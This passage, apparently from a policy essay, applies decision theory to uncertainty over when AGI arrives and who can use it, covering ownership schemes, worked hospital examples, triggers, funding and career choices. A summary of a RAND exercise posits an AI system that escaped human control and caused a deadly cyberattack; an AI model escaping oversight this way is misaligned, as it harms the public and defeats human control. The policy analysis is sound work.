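A national project could be very secretive. Bostrom notes that Truman did not know about the original Manhattan Project until he became president. But state ownership doesn't always keep a technology from the public. The American military built the satellite navigation system GPS and let civilians use it, but deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until 2000. A government with AGI might likewise release a weakened version and keep the full one for its agencies.

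An international project would spread control more widely, but Bostrom doubts that a project with staff from many countries could keep its secrets. It also wouldn't stop anyone from building a rival system, as the Soviet Union did with its satellite network, Intersputnik. Governments would need a separate agreement to ban competing projects, which could take years to negotiate, and there may not be time if AGI arrives by 2030.

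Open Global Investment could start sooner because it relies on ordinary company law. In Bostrom's example, a public company sells several classes of share, which all carry a claim on profits but have different numbers of votes. Citizens of rival countries may buy them, perhaps with a cap of 20% on the total held by any one country's citizens. The host government keeps its power to regulate the company but promises not to seize it or tax it punitively. To make the promise credible, the company might place data centres abroad, or even give foreign governments electronic keys that could together shut down its data centres in America. Owners everywhere would then have a reason to protect the company, and rival states would have somewhat less reason to race it.

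Bostrom argues that shareholder ownership of AGI would be fairer than nationalisation. He compares their Gini coefficients, which run from 0, when everyone has an equal share, to 1, when one person has everything. If Americans alone owned AGI in equal parts, the worldwide coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership in general. Shareholder ownership would include the many people outside the United States who own some shares or have a pension fund, but it would do nothing for those who own none, and an American with no savings would be worse off than under an equal national stake. People who bought shares after the market had priced in AGI would also gain much less than the founders.

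Shares don't bring a right to use the product, either. The public can buy shares in Lockheed Martin but can't buy its fighter jets. Bostrom says the host government could block sales abroad, and might keep the best abilities from its own citizens because it considers them too dangerous. Shareholders could vote for wider sales, though those with the most votes might prefer higher prices. Bostrom leaves open whether there should be one such company or several. Several would be better for public access, because with only one, governments may help it buy up or hold back its competitors, which would remove the main pressure on it to sell.

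The electronic keys seem the least realistic part, since a government that considered AGI vital to its defence would be unlikely to let other countries switch it off. The rest is closer to what exists now. Alphabet and Meta are already publicly traded, so many people own a small part of a company that might build AGI, but their access to its models still depends on what the company decides to sell.

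### Making a developer sell

None of the AI laws described above requires a company to offer its best system to the public. Competition law comes closest to requiring this. In 2004 the European Commission ordered Microsoft to give rivals the information they needed to make their products work with Windows, and Microsoft fought the order in court until 2007. A similar case over AGI might not end until several more generations of models had been released, and it would probably help competing businesses before anyone else.

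A government has quicker methods if the developer needs something from it. It could make public access a condition of a subsidy, a large contract or a power connection for a data centre. Once a system was on sale, the government could also pay for schools and hospitals to use it. These methods depend on the government wanting its citizens to have AGI and the developer needing its help, so they would work best before the system was finished, while the company still needed land, electricity and money. Bostrom suggests that an AGI company might also offer some tools free or at cost to avoid public resentment.

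## Methods for deciding when neither answer is known

Some people must decide before forecasters agree on when AGI will exist, or before its builder announces who may use it. Decision theory, the study of choosing under uncertainty, gives them a way to do this with rough probabilities. The first step is to list the outcomes that could change which choice is best.

### Three outcomes by a chosen date

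On any given date, one of three things will be true:

1. No AGI: nobody has built it.
2. Closed AGI: somebody has built it, but the public can't use it.
3. Open AGI: the public can use it, whether or not anyone has published the weights.

The probabilities of no AGI, closed AGI and open AGI by that date follow from the chance that AGI exists by then and the chance that the public can use it by then. In the invented example given with the formula linking these two chances, they are 30% and 16%, so the probability is 70% for no AGI, 14% for closed AGI and 16% for open AGI.

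Some decisions depend only on whether AGI exists. A system that can break into a bank's network is a danger to the bank even if nobody can buy it. A break-in in July 2026, for example, involved an unreleased OpenAI model. Safety research has to be ready when somebody first switches on an AGI, which may be long before anyone sells one.

Other decisions depend on whether the decision-maker can use AGI. A company gains nothing by buying software or redesigning a job for an AGI it can't use. For that company, closed AGI is much the same as no AGI, except that a competitor might have access. The company therefore needs a forecast of public access.

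### A worked example

Suppose a group of hospitals has money for one project this year and will judge the result at the end of 2032. It can repair its buildings, strengthen its computer security, or redesign its clerical jobs around AGI. All the numbers in the table are invented. The payoffs are benefits minus costs, in millions of dollars.

| Action | No AGI (60%) | Closed AGI (25%) | Open AGI (15%) |
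|---|---|---|---|
| Repair buildings | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Strengthen security | 5 | 15 | 15 |
| Redesign jobs | −2 | −2 | 28 |

The expected value of an action is the sum of its payoffs, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome:

- Repairs: 8
- Security: 0.60 × 5 + 0.25 × 15 + 0.15 × 15 = 9
- Redesign: 0.60 × (−2) + 0.25 × (−2) + 0.15 × 28 = 2.5

Security is the best choice. In this example, AGI has a 40% chance of existing. A board that mistook this for the chance of being able to use AGI would value the redesign at 0.60 × (−2) + 0.40 × 28 = 10 and choose it, although it is the worst of the three projects.

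The board can also work out when its best choice would change. Let q be the probability that AGI exists and u the probability that the hospitals can use it. Repairs are worth 8, security 5 + 10q and the redesign −2 + 30u. Security beats repairs once q passes 30%. If q stays at 40%, the redesign beats security only once u passes about 37%, which would require a 92% chance that an AGI built by the end of 2032 was also public by then. The board therefore doesn't need to settle whether u is 10% or 25%, because security is the best choice either way. It does need to define access, since a public version that refused to handle medical records would be no use for these jobs.

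### The costs of acting too early and too late

The 30% switching point comes from the costs of two possible mistakes. If the hospitals strengthen security and AGI doesn't arrive, they are $3 million worse off than if they had repaired the buildings. If they repair the buildings and AGI does arrive, they are $7 million worse off than if they had strengthened security. In general, let p be the probability of an event, c the cost of preparing for it needlessly, and L the loss from failing to prepare when it happens. Preparing is better when

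p > c / (c + L)

In the example this is 3/10. If L were 297 instead of 7, a 1% chance would be enough.

80,000 Hours gives the example of an aeroplane that 30% of experts say will explode and 70% say won't. A passenger shouldn't treat that disagreement as a reason to board. The example is persuasive partly because missing a flight is a small loss, whereas some precautions against AGI would mean large losses. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists the possible harms for governments considering a treaty against work that could lead to superintelligence. Wrongly continuing the work could lead to human extinction. Wrongly halting it would mean giving up economic, medical and scientific benefits, and countries that keep to the treaty may fall behind those that don't.

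Sarma and colleagues describe the same disagreement over policy in general. If AGI arrives in the early 2030s and nobody has prepared, companies may deploy dangerous systems without safeguards. If it arrives in 2050, governments that prepared in the 2020s will have hired experts and built testing centres early, but both would have been useful anyway. Premature rules, however, favour large companies that can afford to comply, and may block defensive uses of AI. They may also discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions lost as a result.

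The argument for acting early is therefore strong when c is small, as it is for hiring people who can test AI systems. It doesn't automatically justify a ban on training larger models, for which c could be enormous.

### Waiting for information

The calculation so far assumes that the hospitals must choose now. If they could learn the outcome first, they would choose repairs if there was going to be no AGI, security if AGI was going to be closed, and the redesign if it was going to be open. On average this would be worth

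0.60 × 8 + 0.25 × 15 + 0.15 × 28 = 12.75

or $3.75 million more than choosing security today. They should wait for certain knowledge if waiting costs less than that. Learning only whether AGI will exist would be worth $1.8 million, and learning only whether the public will be able to use it would be worth $2 million. In this example, at least, the question that forecasters have mostly ignored is slightly the more valuable one to answer.

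Waiting is worth most when an action can't be undone. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, analysed this in 1974. They identified what is called quasi-option value, which the OECD describes as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only when the outcome is uncertain, the action is irreversible and there is a chance to learn more by waiting. Publishing an AGI's weights, which a developer can postpone but not undo, meets all three conditions.

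Failing to act can also be irreversible. If hospitals put off security work until attackers have AGI, they can't make any stolen patient records secret again. They might therefore be right to delay the redesign but not the security work.

Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed the information would arrive whether or not the project went ahead. This often isn't true of AI tools, since a hospital learns how well its clerks work with them mainly by trying them. So a small, easily reversed trial in one department may be better than waiting or redesigning every job.

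Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, apply similar reasoning to governments, which they think should build the capacity to regulate now and decide later how to use it. They oppose detailed rules now because governments are bad at predicting technology. One of their examples is the American Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. But recruiting scarce experts, arranging secure testing and designing flexible legal powers take years, so a government that starts when the risks are obvious will probably be too late.

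This is a sensible response to long lead times, but Winter and Bullock probably underestimate its risks. They expect it to place only negligible burdens on AI companies, yet the US government used flexible powers of this kind to force Fable 5 offline.

### Giving more weight to outcomes one can influence

An unlikely outcome can matter more to a decision than a likely one if acting would make a much bigger difference in the unlikely case. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government is considering a centre to test AI systems for security risks, and gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2030 and a 50% chance of arriving after 2040. The centre would prevent $30 billion of damage if AGI came by 2030, because little else would be ready, but only $5 billion if it came after 2040, because others would have built similar centres by then. The early outcome contributes 0.20 × 30 = $6 billion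 to the centre's expected value, and the late one contributes 0.50 × 5 = $2.5 billion. The government should therefore design the centre mainly for early AGI.

The same reasoning can support planning for later dates. Sarma and colleagues warn that many preparations might not be ready in time if AGI arrived between 2026 and 2029. If the centre took five years to open, it would prevent nothing by 2030, so the government should design it for a later arrival of AGI or find something quicker.

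Influence is a reason to work on an outcome, not to believe that it is more likely. The hospital's payoffs already include how much each project helps in each outcome, so adding a weight for influence would count it twice.

### Scenarios, robust policies and triggers

Sarma and colleagues advise planners to use forecasts to build scenarios instead of planning for the most likely date. Military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is. For AGI, too, Sarma and colleagues recommend concentrating on scenarios that are plausible, would have serious consequences and would be hard to handle, especially without preparation.

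One method is to sort policies by how much they depend on when AGI arrives. Governments will need technical experts, the ability to test AI systems and forums for international coordination whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050, and even if a different method produces it. The case for strict safety requirements in the near term depends on AGI being close, while the case for waiting to see what happens to jobs depends on it being further away. Policymakers should state these assumptions openly so that they can notice when the evidence starts to contradict them.

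Planners can also look for robust choices without using probabilities, by choosing the action whose largest regret is smallest. An action's regret for a given outcome is how much worse it does than the best action for that outcome. In the hospital example, the largest regret is 20 for repairs, 17 for the redesign and 13 for security, so security does best on this test too. But the method gives a one-in-a-million outcome the same weight as one with an even chance, and planners still have to judge which outcomes are plausible enough to include.

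Different policies also need different signals, or triggers, for action. The table summarizes the advice of Sarma and colleagues.

| Policy area | What should prompt action | What has to begin earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Security and safety | Evidence that a system has a dangerous ability, even if nobody can buy it | Access to unreleased models, and staff who can test them |
| Research, talent and infrastructure | No trigger, because support should be continuous | All of it |
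| Help for workers | Measured effects on jobs, wages and productivity | Funds for unemployment insurance, retraining places and benefits that workers keep between jobs |

Security policy therefore depends mainly on whether AGI exists, while help for workers depends more on how widely people use it.

Sarma and colleagues want specific triggers that prompt a reassessment, not an automatic response. AI systems have already passed professional examinations and beaten tests meant to last for years, and policy has not changed dramatically. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, and people then dispute what crossing them means.

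A useful trigger would have to name the measure and the organisation that will report it. One proposed trigger is that AI substantially automates more than half of AI research. On Anthropic's index for August 2026, Claude led 26% of the work and did at least large parts of over 90% of it, so whether the trigger has been met depends on which share is used. Another proposed trigger is that AI completes, without help, software projects that last several weeks. METR's test can't yet measure this reliably.

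Sarma and colleagues suggest watching five areas: reasoning on unfamiliar problems, automation of AI research, economic value, investment in computing, and abilities that affect national security. In early 2026, they wrote that the best models were well below expert level on ARC-AGI-2 and FrontierMath. By September, the best scores on these tests were about 95% and 94%. This supports their view that yearly assessments would be too slow if AGI might arrive this decade.

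None of the five areas directly covers public access, so someone whose decision depends on it could also track how long developers keep new models to themselves and which abilities they block in the versions they sell.

### Resilience instead of prediction

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject policies based on the estimated probability of an AI catastrophe. They don't expect experts with opposing views of AI to agree, and they think a compromise could fail because measures against one danger may worsen another. For example, limiting powerful AI to a few companies might help governments contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate power, and a flaw in one model could affect everyone who relied on it, as flaws in Microsoft Windows once let worms spread among its users' computers.

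Their alternative is resilience, a society's capacity to absorb shocks and keep functioning. They group the measures that would increase it under four headings:

1. Protecting the foundations of democracy, including a free press and fair labour markets.
2. Building knowledge and institutions, for example by funding research on AI risks, hiring technical experts in government and requiring developers to be more transparent.
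3. Preparing specific defences, such as early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and incentives for defenders to adopt AI.
4. Spreading control over AI through competition, open releases and several regulators.

Narayanan and Kapoor call the first three groups "no regret" policies because these would help whatever happens with AI. The fourth group would help if AI develops like earlier technologies but could make a superintelligence harder to control. They still recommend pursuing it cautiously and being ready to change course.

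They also want governments to treat reducing uncertainty as a goal in itself. Researchers know little about how criminals use AI, for instance, because databases of AI incidents rely on news reports. Governments could fund direct research, require companies to report serious failures, and bring researchers with opposing views together to test their disagreements. When comparing policies, governments could also consider which would produce better evidence.

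Much of this overlaps with RAND's advice. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), also from RAND, treats resilience as central to national AI strategy too. People who expect much faster progress accept many of the same measures. In Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor joined Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others in supporting independent audits, stronger protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. Kokotajlo and Lifland have since moved their forecasts considerably earlier, which does not make any of these measures less useful.

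The policies in the fourth group affect public access most, and for these policies resilience can't replace probabilities. Someone who thinks a dangerous superintelligence has a 30% chance of existing within ten years has a much stronger reason to oppose open releases than someone who puts the chance at 0.1%. Anyone who recommends open releases for now is implicitly judging the danger to be low, even if they don't state a number.

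### Probabilities that may be too vague to multiply

Narayanan and Kapoor explain their distrust of probabilities in more detail in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an earlier essay in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from similar drivers' records, and astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids using physics and records of smaller impacts. Nobody has comparable data or a reliable model for human extinction caused by AI. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put that risk at 12% or more by 2100, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

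A good track record doesn't settle who is right. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, while another does the same but never goes below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that, with a standard scoring rule, it would take around 100 million forecasts to show reliably that the second forecaster is worse.

Their objection concerns public policy on extinction. They don't object to private decision makers using such forecasts, and they think forecasts of AI milestones can help governments too. One reader replied that someone who distrusts all the estimates can't be confident that restrictions on AI are unnecessary either. The criticism is fair because the essay claims that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk.

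Vague probabilities are often good enough for decisions like the hospital's. The redesign becomes the best choice at a 37% chance of public AGI, so a board that puts the chance between 5% and 30% can rule it out without a more precise estimate. If the board's range includes 37%, the calculation at least shows which disagreement matters. A board that refuses to estimate still has to choose, and if it chooses the redesign, it is acting as if the chance of access were high.

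Bates argues in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that averages mislead when the probabilities being combined are uncertain by several powers of ten. Someone who thinks the risk of a disaster is equally likely to be 0.1% or 10% has an average estimate of about 5%, which matches neither possibility. If she must make a single choice now, 5% is still the correct figure to multiply by the stakes, but it doesn't show how much she would gain by finding out which of the two is true.

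### Tiny chances of enormous stakes

If a loss is large enough, even a tiny chance of preventing it can outweigh every ordinary concern. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God however unlikely God's existence is. Winter and Bullock come close to it when they argue that a 5% chance of "some positive impact" on the arrival of transformative AI would justify a measure's cost a thousand times over.

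That doesn't follow without knowing the size of the impact, since "some" could mean almost none. A one-in-a-million chance of saving eight billion people saves 8,000 lives on average, and a one-in-a-billion chance saves eight. The right amount to spend would differ a thousandfold, and no forecaster's record could show which chance was correct. A measure might also cause the disaster it was meant to prevent. Winter and Bullock themselves doubt that restrictions in democracies would reduce the long-term danger, because authoritarian states would probably continue the research.

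It is better to compare each project with the best alternative use of the money and to give little weight to results that depend entirely on a tiny, unverifiable probability. Ignoring every chance below some cutoff would be arbitrary, because one can describe a 1% danger as a hundred separate dangers of 0.01% each. The chance that AGI arrives isn't tiny, since even the median LEAP expert's answers imply about a 20% chance by 2039.

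### Triggers that may come too late

A trigger is useful only if it leaves enough time to respond. Suppose a government plans to act once AI can complete two-week projects (80 hours of human work), and AGI arrives once AI can complete one-year projects (2,000 hours). The project length AI can handle would have to double 4.6 times between those two points. The table shows how much warning the government would get if the developer announced each advance immediately or six months late.

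| Doubling time | Warning if announced at once | Warning if announced six months late |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 33 months | 27 months |
| 4 months | 19 months | 13 months |
| 89 days | 14 months | 8 months |

A response that takes two years to prepare would be ready in time only at the slowest of these rates. The government could choose an earlier trigger, such as one-day projects, but it would have more false alarms. It could also pass laws, hire staff and complete other slow steps beforehand, leaving only quick ones for after the trigger. This is the best argument for combining triggers with the early preparation that Winter and Bullock recommend.

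Secrecy is harder to plan for because outsiders can't respond to results they never see. Sarma and colleagues want developers to measure how much of their research is done by AI, in a form they could share if necessary, but recognise that each company may hesitate to go first for fear of competitors and regulators. Narayanan, Kapoor, Kokotajlo and Lifland agree in their joint essay that rapid progress in secret would be dangerous, and that information about new abilities and safety incidents should reach the public quickly. But even an inspection doesn't guarantee that the public will see the results, as Anthropic's cuts to METR's report showed.

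Until companies disclose more, anyone responsible for security has to allow for the possibility that a developer will have had AGI for several months before announcing it. A hospital board waiting to redesign its clerical jobs doesn't have this problem, because it will know when AGI is offered for sale.

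## What the uncertainty means for particular decisions

The main question for a government or a funder of AI safety research is usually when AGI will exist. Students, employees and researchers with long projects also need to know who will be able to use it.

### Preparing a government

RAND has rehearsed government decisions about AGI in a series of exercises called "Day After AGI". *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes the format. Ten to 16 people spend two hours discussing a crisis, often playing the senior officials who advise the American president on national security. The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like today's. An expert briefs the players, and they discuss what to recommend. Then the crisis gets worse or changes direction, and they discuss it again. Notetakers record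 which judgements the advice depended on, and which abilities and plans the players wished the government already had.

According to RAND's Rich Girven, RAND had run 52 of the exercises, using nine scenarios, when it published its first report on them in October 2025. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts the number of exercises in the hundreds.

The first report, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), covers six runs of one scenario. Players first learn that China has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then an American company claims to have already reached AGI and asks the government for support.

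The players' recommendations depended on how much time they thought the government had to respond, which depended on how they defined AGI. Players who thought the first country to get AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have to bypass the government's usual procedures. Those more worried about safety were willing to give up some advantage over China to reach an understanding with it.

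This shows that officials who agree on the facts could still give a president opposite advice because they mean different things by AGI. It is weak evidence about which advice is better. RAND didn't assign definitions or deadlines at random, so players who already favoured confrontation may have adopted a definition that justified it. Also, only 17 of the 50 players in the four runs that Smith and colleagues describe were current or former government officials. The others were analysts from RAND and elsewhere.

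Those four runs began with a cyberattack that killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and the players didn't know who was responsible. If China was responsible, they regarded the attack as an act of war. If an AI system had escaped human control, they wanted China's help at once to stop it spreading. The government couldn't easily treat China as an enemy and ask for its help at the same time, so the players looked for measures that would be useful in either case. They suggested stronger computer security for infrastructure and the armed forces, isolating data centres that attackers might have entered, and plans for disabling dangerous robots and vehicles.

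A government can prepare these measures without knowing when AGI will arrive or who will be able to use it. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly recommends that the United States concentrate on avoiding disaster and keeping its options open, whatever course AGI takes. RAND's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* recommends that the European Union start with a cheaper step, an expert report on preparedness, ideally finished within six months because AGI may be near.

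Public access matters more to a government when the danger comes from people misusing AI. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 people about a virus that someone had designed with AI and released by accident. The players' advice depended partly on whether they preferred to restrict AI models or to focus on the people who might misuse them. A government can restrict a model that runs only on its developer's machines, but it has little hope of doing so once anyone can download the weights. The players' highest priority, better early warning of outbreaks, would help in either case, and against natural diseases too.

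The case for an emergency national programme depends heavily on the belief that an early lead in AGI would last. If competitors could catch up within a few months, as open-weight developers now do with ordinary models, the programme would gain much less. A government that assumes AGI will arrive soon may also help to bring it about sooner, because, as Sarma and colleagues point out, optimistic forecasts attract money and talent, which can speed up development.

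### Money and careers in AI safety

A funder who wants to make AGI safer has to decide how much to spend before it arrives, since money left over afterwards may achieve little. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) presents a tool for calculating the best annual spending rate. It tentatively concludes that funders as a group should spend at least 5% of their capital a year on reducing AI risk, and up to 35% in some cases. At the time, they were spending at most 3%.

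How much a good spending schedule helps depends on when AGI arrives and how hard it is to make safe. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* estimates that, if the problem is moderately hard, the best schedule does 39% better than a low, constant rate of spending when the median date for AGI is 2030, and 12% better when it is 2050. If the problem is very hard, the gains are only 12% and 2%, respectively. The model has important limitations. It deals poorly with research that other people would do anyway, which matters most if AGI is far off, and it assumes that returns to extra spending diminish at the same rate in every year.

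*How important are accurate AI timelines for the optimal spending schedule* (Cook, 2022) uses the same model to estimate the value of a better forecast. A funder that went from being nearly certain of a medium-term date to being nearly certain of an early one would do 40% better by changing its spending to match. If it changed its mind in the other direction, the gain would be 20%. So in this model, expecting AGI too late is a bigger mistake than expecting it too early.

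A simpler calculation shows what would justify waiting. Suppose a donor keeps a dollar for a year. It grows at a rate r, there is a probability p that AGI arrives first and makes the gift useless, and the donor's choices a year from now are k times as effective as today's. Waiting is better when

(1 + r) × (1 − p) × k > 1

With growth of 7% and a 10% chance of AGI within the year, the donor needs to become only about 4% better at choosing. If the chance of AGI were 40%, she would need to become 56% better.

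A commenter on *Reasons to sell frontier lab equity to donate now* argues that donors may well learn that much. The commenter had put part of their wealth into a fund that can give only to registered charities, and a year later thought the best opportunities were elsewhere. *Contra MacAskill on saving money* replies to the philosopher Will MacAskill, who favors giving away perhaps hundreds of millions of dollars a year now and saving the rest for a period of very rapid AI progress. The reply argues that donors learn mostly by giving and then checking the results, and that moving quickly from small gifts to huge ones rarely works well. This is a good argument for donors who have made few grants, but less convincing for those who have already made hundreds.

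The supply of good projects also limits how fast anyone can spend. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within several years, but most of the money depends on a tiny number of people who can vet projects. The article is meant to recruit such people, which is a reason to emphasise the shortage. If it is right, though, a funder who thinks AGI is near should first pay for more people to evaluate and run projects. Qureshi (2026), summarising her interview with Benjamin Todd, gives the example of METR, which has about 30 promising projects but only enough staff to start one or two a quarter. At that rate, starting them all would take four to eight years.

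People choosing careers face a similar decision, but they can't divide their time as easily as a funder can divide money. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Toby Ord argues that they should plan for a wide range of dates. His median for AI that transforms the world is 2038, and his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years away. He thinks such AI has about a one-in-five chance of arriving within five years. A book takes about five years to have an effect, so he would cut its expected value by a fifth, which is often too little to change the decision to write it.

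The size of the cut depends on the forecast. In early 2026, when Ord was writing, Daniel Kokotajlo's median for AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks was 2030. On that forecast, a five-year project would lose at least half its expected value. Both calculations assume that a project finished after AGI arrives is worth nothing, which seems too pessimistic for a trained researcher or a well-run organisation.

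Ord guesses that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it will still be their best about half the time after they account for AI. People's best option is often several times better than their second best. But he notes that far fewer people work on AI safety now than probably will later, so direct work today has an extra advantage that sometimes outweighs the risk of finishing too late.

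A reader of *Broad Timelines* commented on the Effective Altruism Forum that work aimed at early AGI usually remains useful if AGI comes late, while work aimed at late AGI is less useful if AGI comes early. This is plausible for general skills and testing methods, but less so for work that depends on particular companies, politicians or model designs. Ord points out that language models of the present kind didn't exist nine years before he wrote.

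People also disagree about how much each kind of work can achieve. *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage* considers how good the future would be if AGI came early or late. If it came later, more people could have powerful AI. The paper tentatively predicts that this would be good, although AI might help some of them make biological weapons. How many people have it would depend on public access as much as on timing. A later arrival could also give China more influence, which the paper counts as a disadvantage.

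The best plan also depends on a person's position. 80,000 Hours' *Why AGI could be here soon* typically advises people with some work experience to spend 20 to 200 hours reading about AI and meeting people in the field, and then to apply for jobs. Todd told Qureshi that a new graduate and a senior official needn't plan for the same date because they have very different amounts of influence. The official may have more influence this year than she will ever have again, while the graduate will probably have far more in ten years. The graduate would have a reason to skip a long training program if AGI became very likely to arrive before the program ended.

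### Education, work and savings

The date that matters to most workers is when employers can use AGI at an acceptable price. Until then, AI does part of a job, which often makes the person who does the rest more valuable.

Todd gives the example of radiologists, who spend only about a third of their time analysing images. Even if AI did all of that instantly, a radiologist could handle at most 50% more patients, and Todd thinks the real gain is 20% to 30%. Hospitals still need radiologists for everything else, and in the United States they earn about $500,000 a year. Cash machines had a similar effect on bank tellers. The machines halved the staff a branch needed, but banks opened more branches in response, and the number of tellers rose for 20 years. It fell only after customers began banking on their phones.

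Economists disagree about what happens to wages and jobs once AI can do everything. In a model from Epoch AI that Todd describes, wages rise tenfold even after AGI exists, then collapse years later once businesses have fully adopted it. If people always kept 1% of tasks, wages could keep rising indefinitely. Alex Imas expects growth in jobs where customers want a human, such as care work and luxury services. These outcomes depend heavily on whether people keep the last few tasks, which nobody can yet measure.

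There was little sign of a collapse in late 2026. Todd reports that people used AI for 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025, more than the 4% most forecasters had expected, and that there had been no large effect on total employment. But for a student about to start work, employment figures by age and occupation are much more useful than the national total. If workers under 26 in the occupations most exposed to AI made up 2% of all workers, and employers cut their number by a fifth, total employment would fall by only 0.4%, which would be hard to notice among ordinary economic fluctuations. Companies can also stop hiring beginners long before they dismiss anyone.

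Todd nevertheless advises a student who could become a consultant not to train as a plumber instead. Office jobs still pay much more, so trade wages may take a long time to overtake them. He would look for office work that is harder for AI, such as managing people or dealing with messy situations. He recommends a trade more strongly than he would have before only to someone who was already undecided.

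How soon the wages would cross depends on how fast they change. Suppose an office job pays $80,000 and a trade pays $60,000. If the office wage falls 1% a year while the trade wage rises 1%, they meet after about 14 years. At 3% a year, they meet in less than five years, soon after a four-year degree would end. A student who expected changes that fast would have good reason to reject Todd's advice, unless she also expected robots to take over plumbing work soon afterwards.

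The effect on saving is less clear, because the prospect of getting richer is a reason to save less and the risk of losing one's wages is a reason to save more. Suppose a worker spends $50,000 a year, and the value of an extra dollar to her is inversely proportional to how much she spends. If AGI doubles her spending, a dollar will be worth half as much to her as it is now. If she loses her job and has to live on $10,000, it will be worth five times as much. Ignoring interest, a saved dollar is worth more on average than one spent today when

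0.5 × (1 − p) + 5 × p > 1

where p is the probability that she loses her job. This is true once p exceeds one in nine, or about 11%. A fairly small risk of a large loss can therefore outweigh a much more likely gain. Generous unemployment benefits would raise that threshold, and so would a serious chance of human extinction.

Faster growth would probably also raise the return on savings. A higher return encourages saving, because each dollar grows more, but it also lets someone saving for a fixed sum put less aside.

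Who gains from AGI depends partly on who can use it. If one company kept AGI to itself, its owners might collect most of the profits, and people who live only on wages could miss out. If many companies sold AGI, competition would lower prices for everyone, but more employers could use it to replace staff. A household therefore can't tell whether to save more or less just from a forecast that AGI will exist by 2035.

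### Long research projects

In *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (1999), the astronomers Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues worked out when a researcher should postpone a long calculation and wait for a faster computer. They assumed that the computing power available for a given price doubled every 18 months. The paper was partly a joke, but its mathematics is correct and also applies to research with AI.

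Suppose a job would take T months with today's tools, and the speed of new tools doubles every d months. A researcher who waits w months and then starts will finish after

w + T × 2^(−w/d)

months. The first term is the wait and the second is the time the job takes with the faster tool. Waiting one more month adds a month to the first term. At the start, it also shortens the second by T × (ln 2)/d months. Waiting therefore pays only if

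T > d / ln 2

When d is 18, the threshold is about 26 months. A shorter job will finish soonest if the researcher starts now. For a longer job, the best wait is (d/ln 2) × ln(T × ln 2/d) months, after which the job takes d/ln 2 months whatever its original length. For example, a job of 41.2 months should wait a year, after which it takes 26 months and finishes about three months earlier than if the researcher had started at once.

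The faster tool may not be available to her, however. Suppose she will be able to use it with probability q and otherwise has to use today's tools after her wait. The expected finishing time is

w + T × [(1 − q) + q × 2^(−w/d)]

and the threshold rises to d/(q ln 2). If q is 0.5, she should wait only if the job would take more than about 52 months. The table gives the threshold in months for other values.

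| Speed doubles every | Certain access | 50% chance of access | 25% chance of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 6 | 12 | 23 |
| 7 months | 10 | 20 | 40 |
| 18 months | 26 | 52 | 104 |

A constant delay between developers getting a tool and the public getting it, such as six months, doesn't change the threshold, because the public's tools still improve at the same rate. The threshold rises if she might never get the better tool, for instance because the developer blocks work in her field.

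The doubling times of four and seven months match estimates for METR's time horizon, but a researcher shouldn't assume they are the right values for d, because her own work may speed up much more slowly. If AI speeds up only half of a project, the threshold doubles again. A study that follows patients for five years will still take at least five years, however quickly AI can analyse the results. *Simulations* (2012), which restates the rule for physicists, also warns that Moore's law is only an extrapolation and will fail at some point. Any trend in AI is also only an extrapolation, and will fail at some point too.

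The rule also matters less when researchers can change tools partway through. Gottbrath and colleagues assumed a fixed budget for one computer, but most researchers can start with today's AI and move to a better one later. In the 41.2-month example, a researcher who starts now and changes tools after a year has 29.2 months of work left, which takes 18.4 months at the new speed. She finishes after about 30 months, compared with 38 if she had waited a year before starting.

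The same is true if AGI arrives as a single jump. Suppose a project would take five years, and there is a 50% chance that in two years the researcher will be able to use an AGI that finishes it in six months. If she waits two years to find out, she will finish after 57 months on average. Starting now and using the AGI if it becomes available reduces the average to 45 months. She will also have learned which questions are worth asking, which may help her get more from the AGI.

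Waiting can still make sense for someone who cares more about effort than about the finishing date. If working speed doubles every 18 months, postponing a ten-month job for a year reduces it to 6.3 months of work, though the job would finish eight months later. She may prefer to wait if she has other useful work to do first, especially work that AI won't speed up.

A researcher may also lose out if others can use an AGI and she can't. Anyone who had spent years on one of the problems that OpenAI's unreleased mathematics model solved might have lost the chance to solve it first. A researcher whose project's value depends on being first needs to consider when anyone will first have AGI, as well as when she will.
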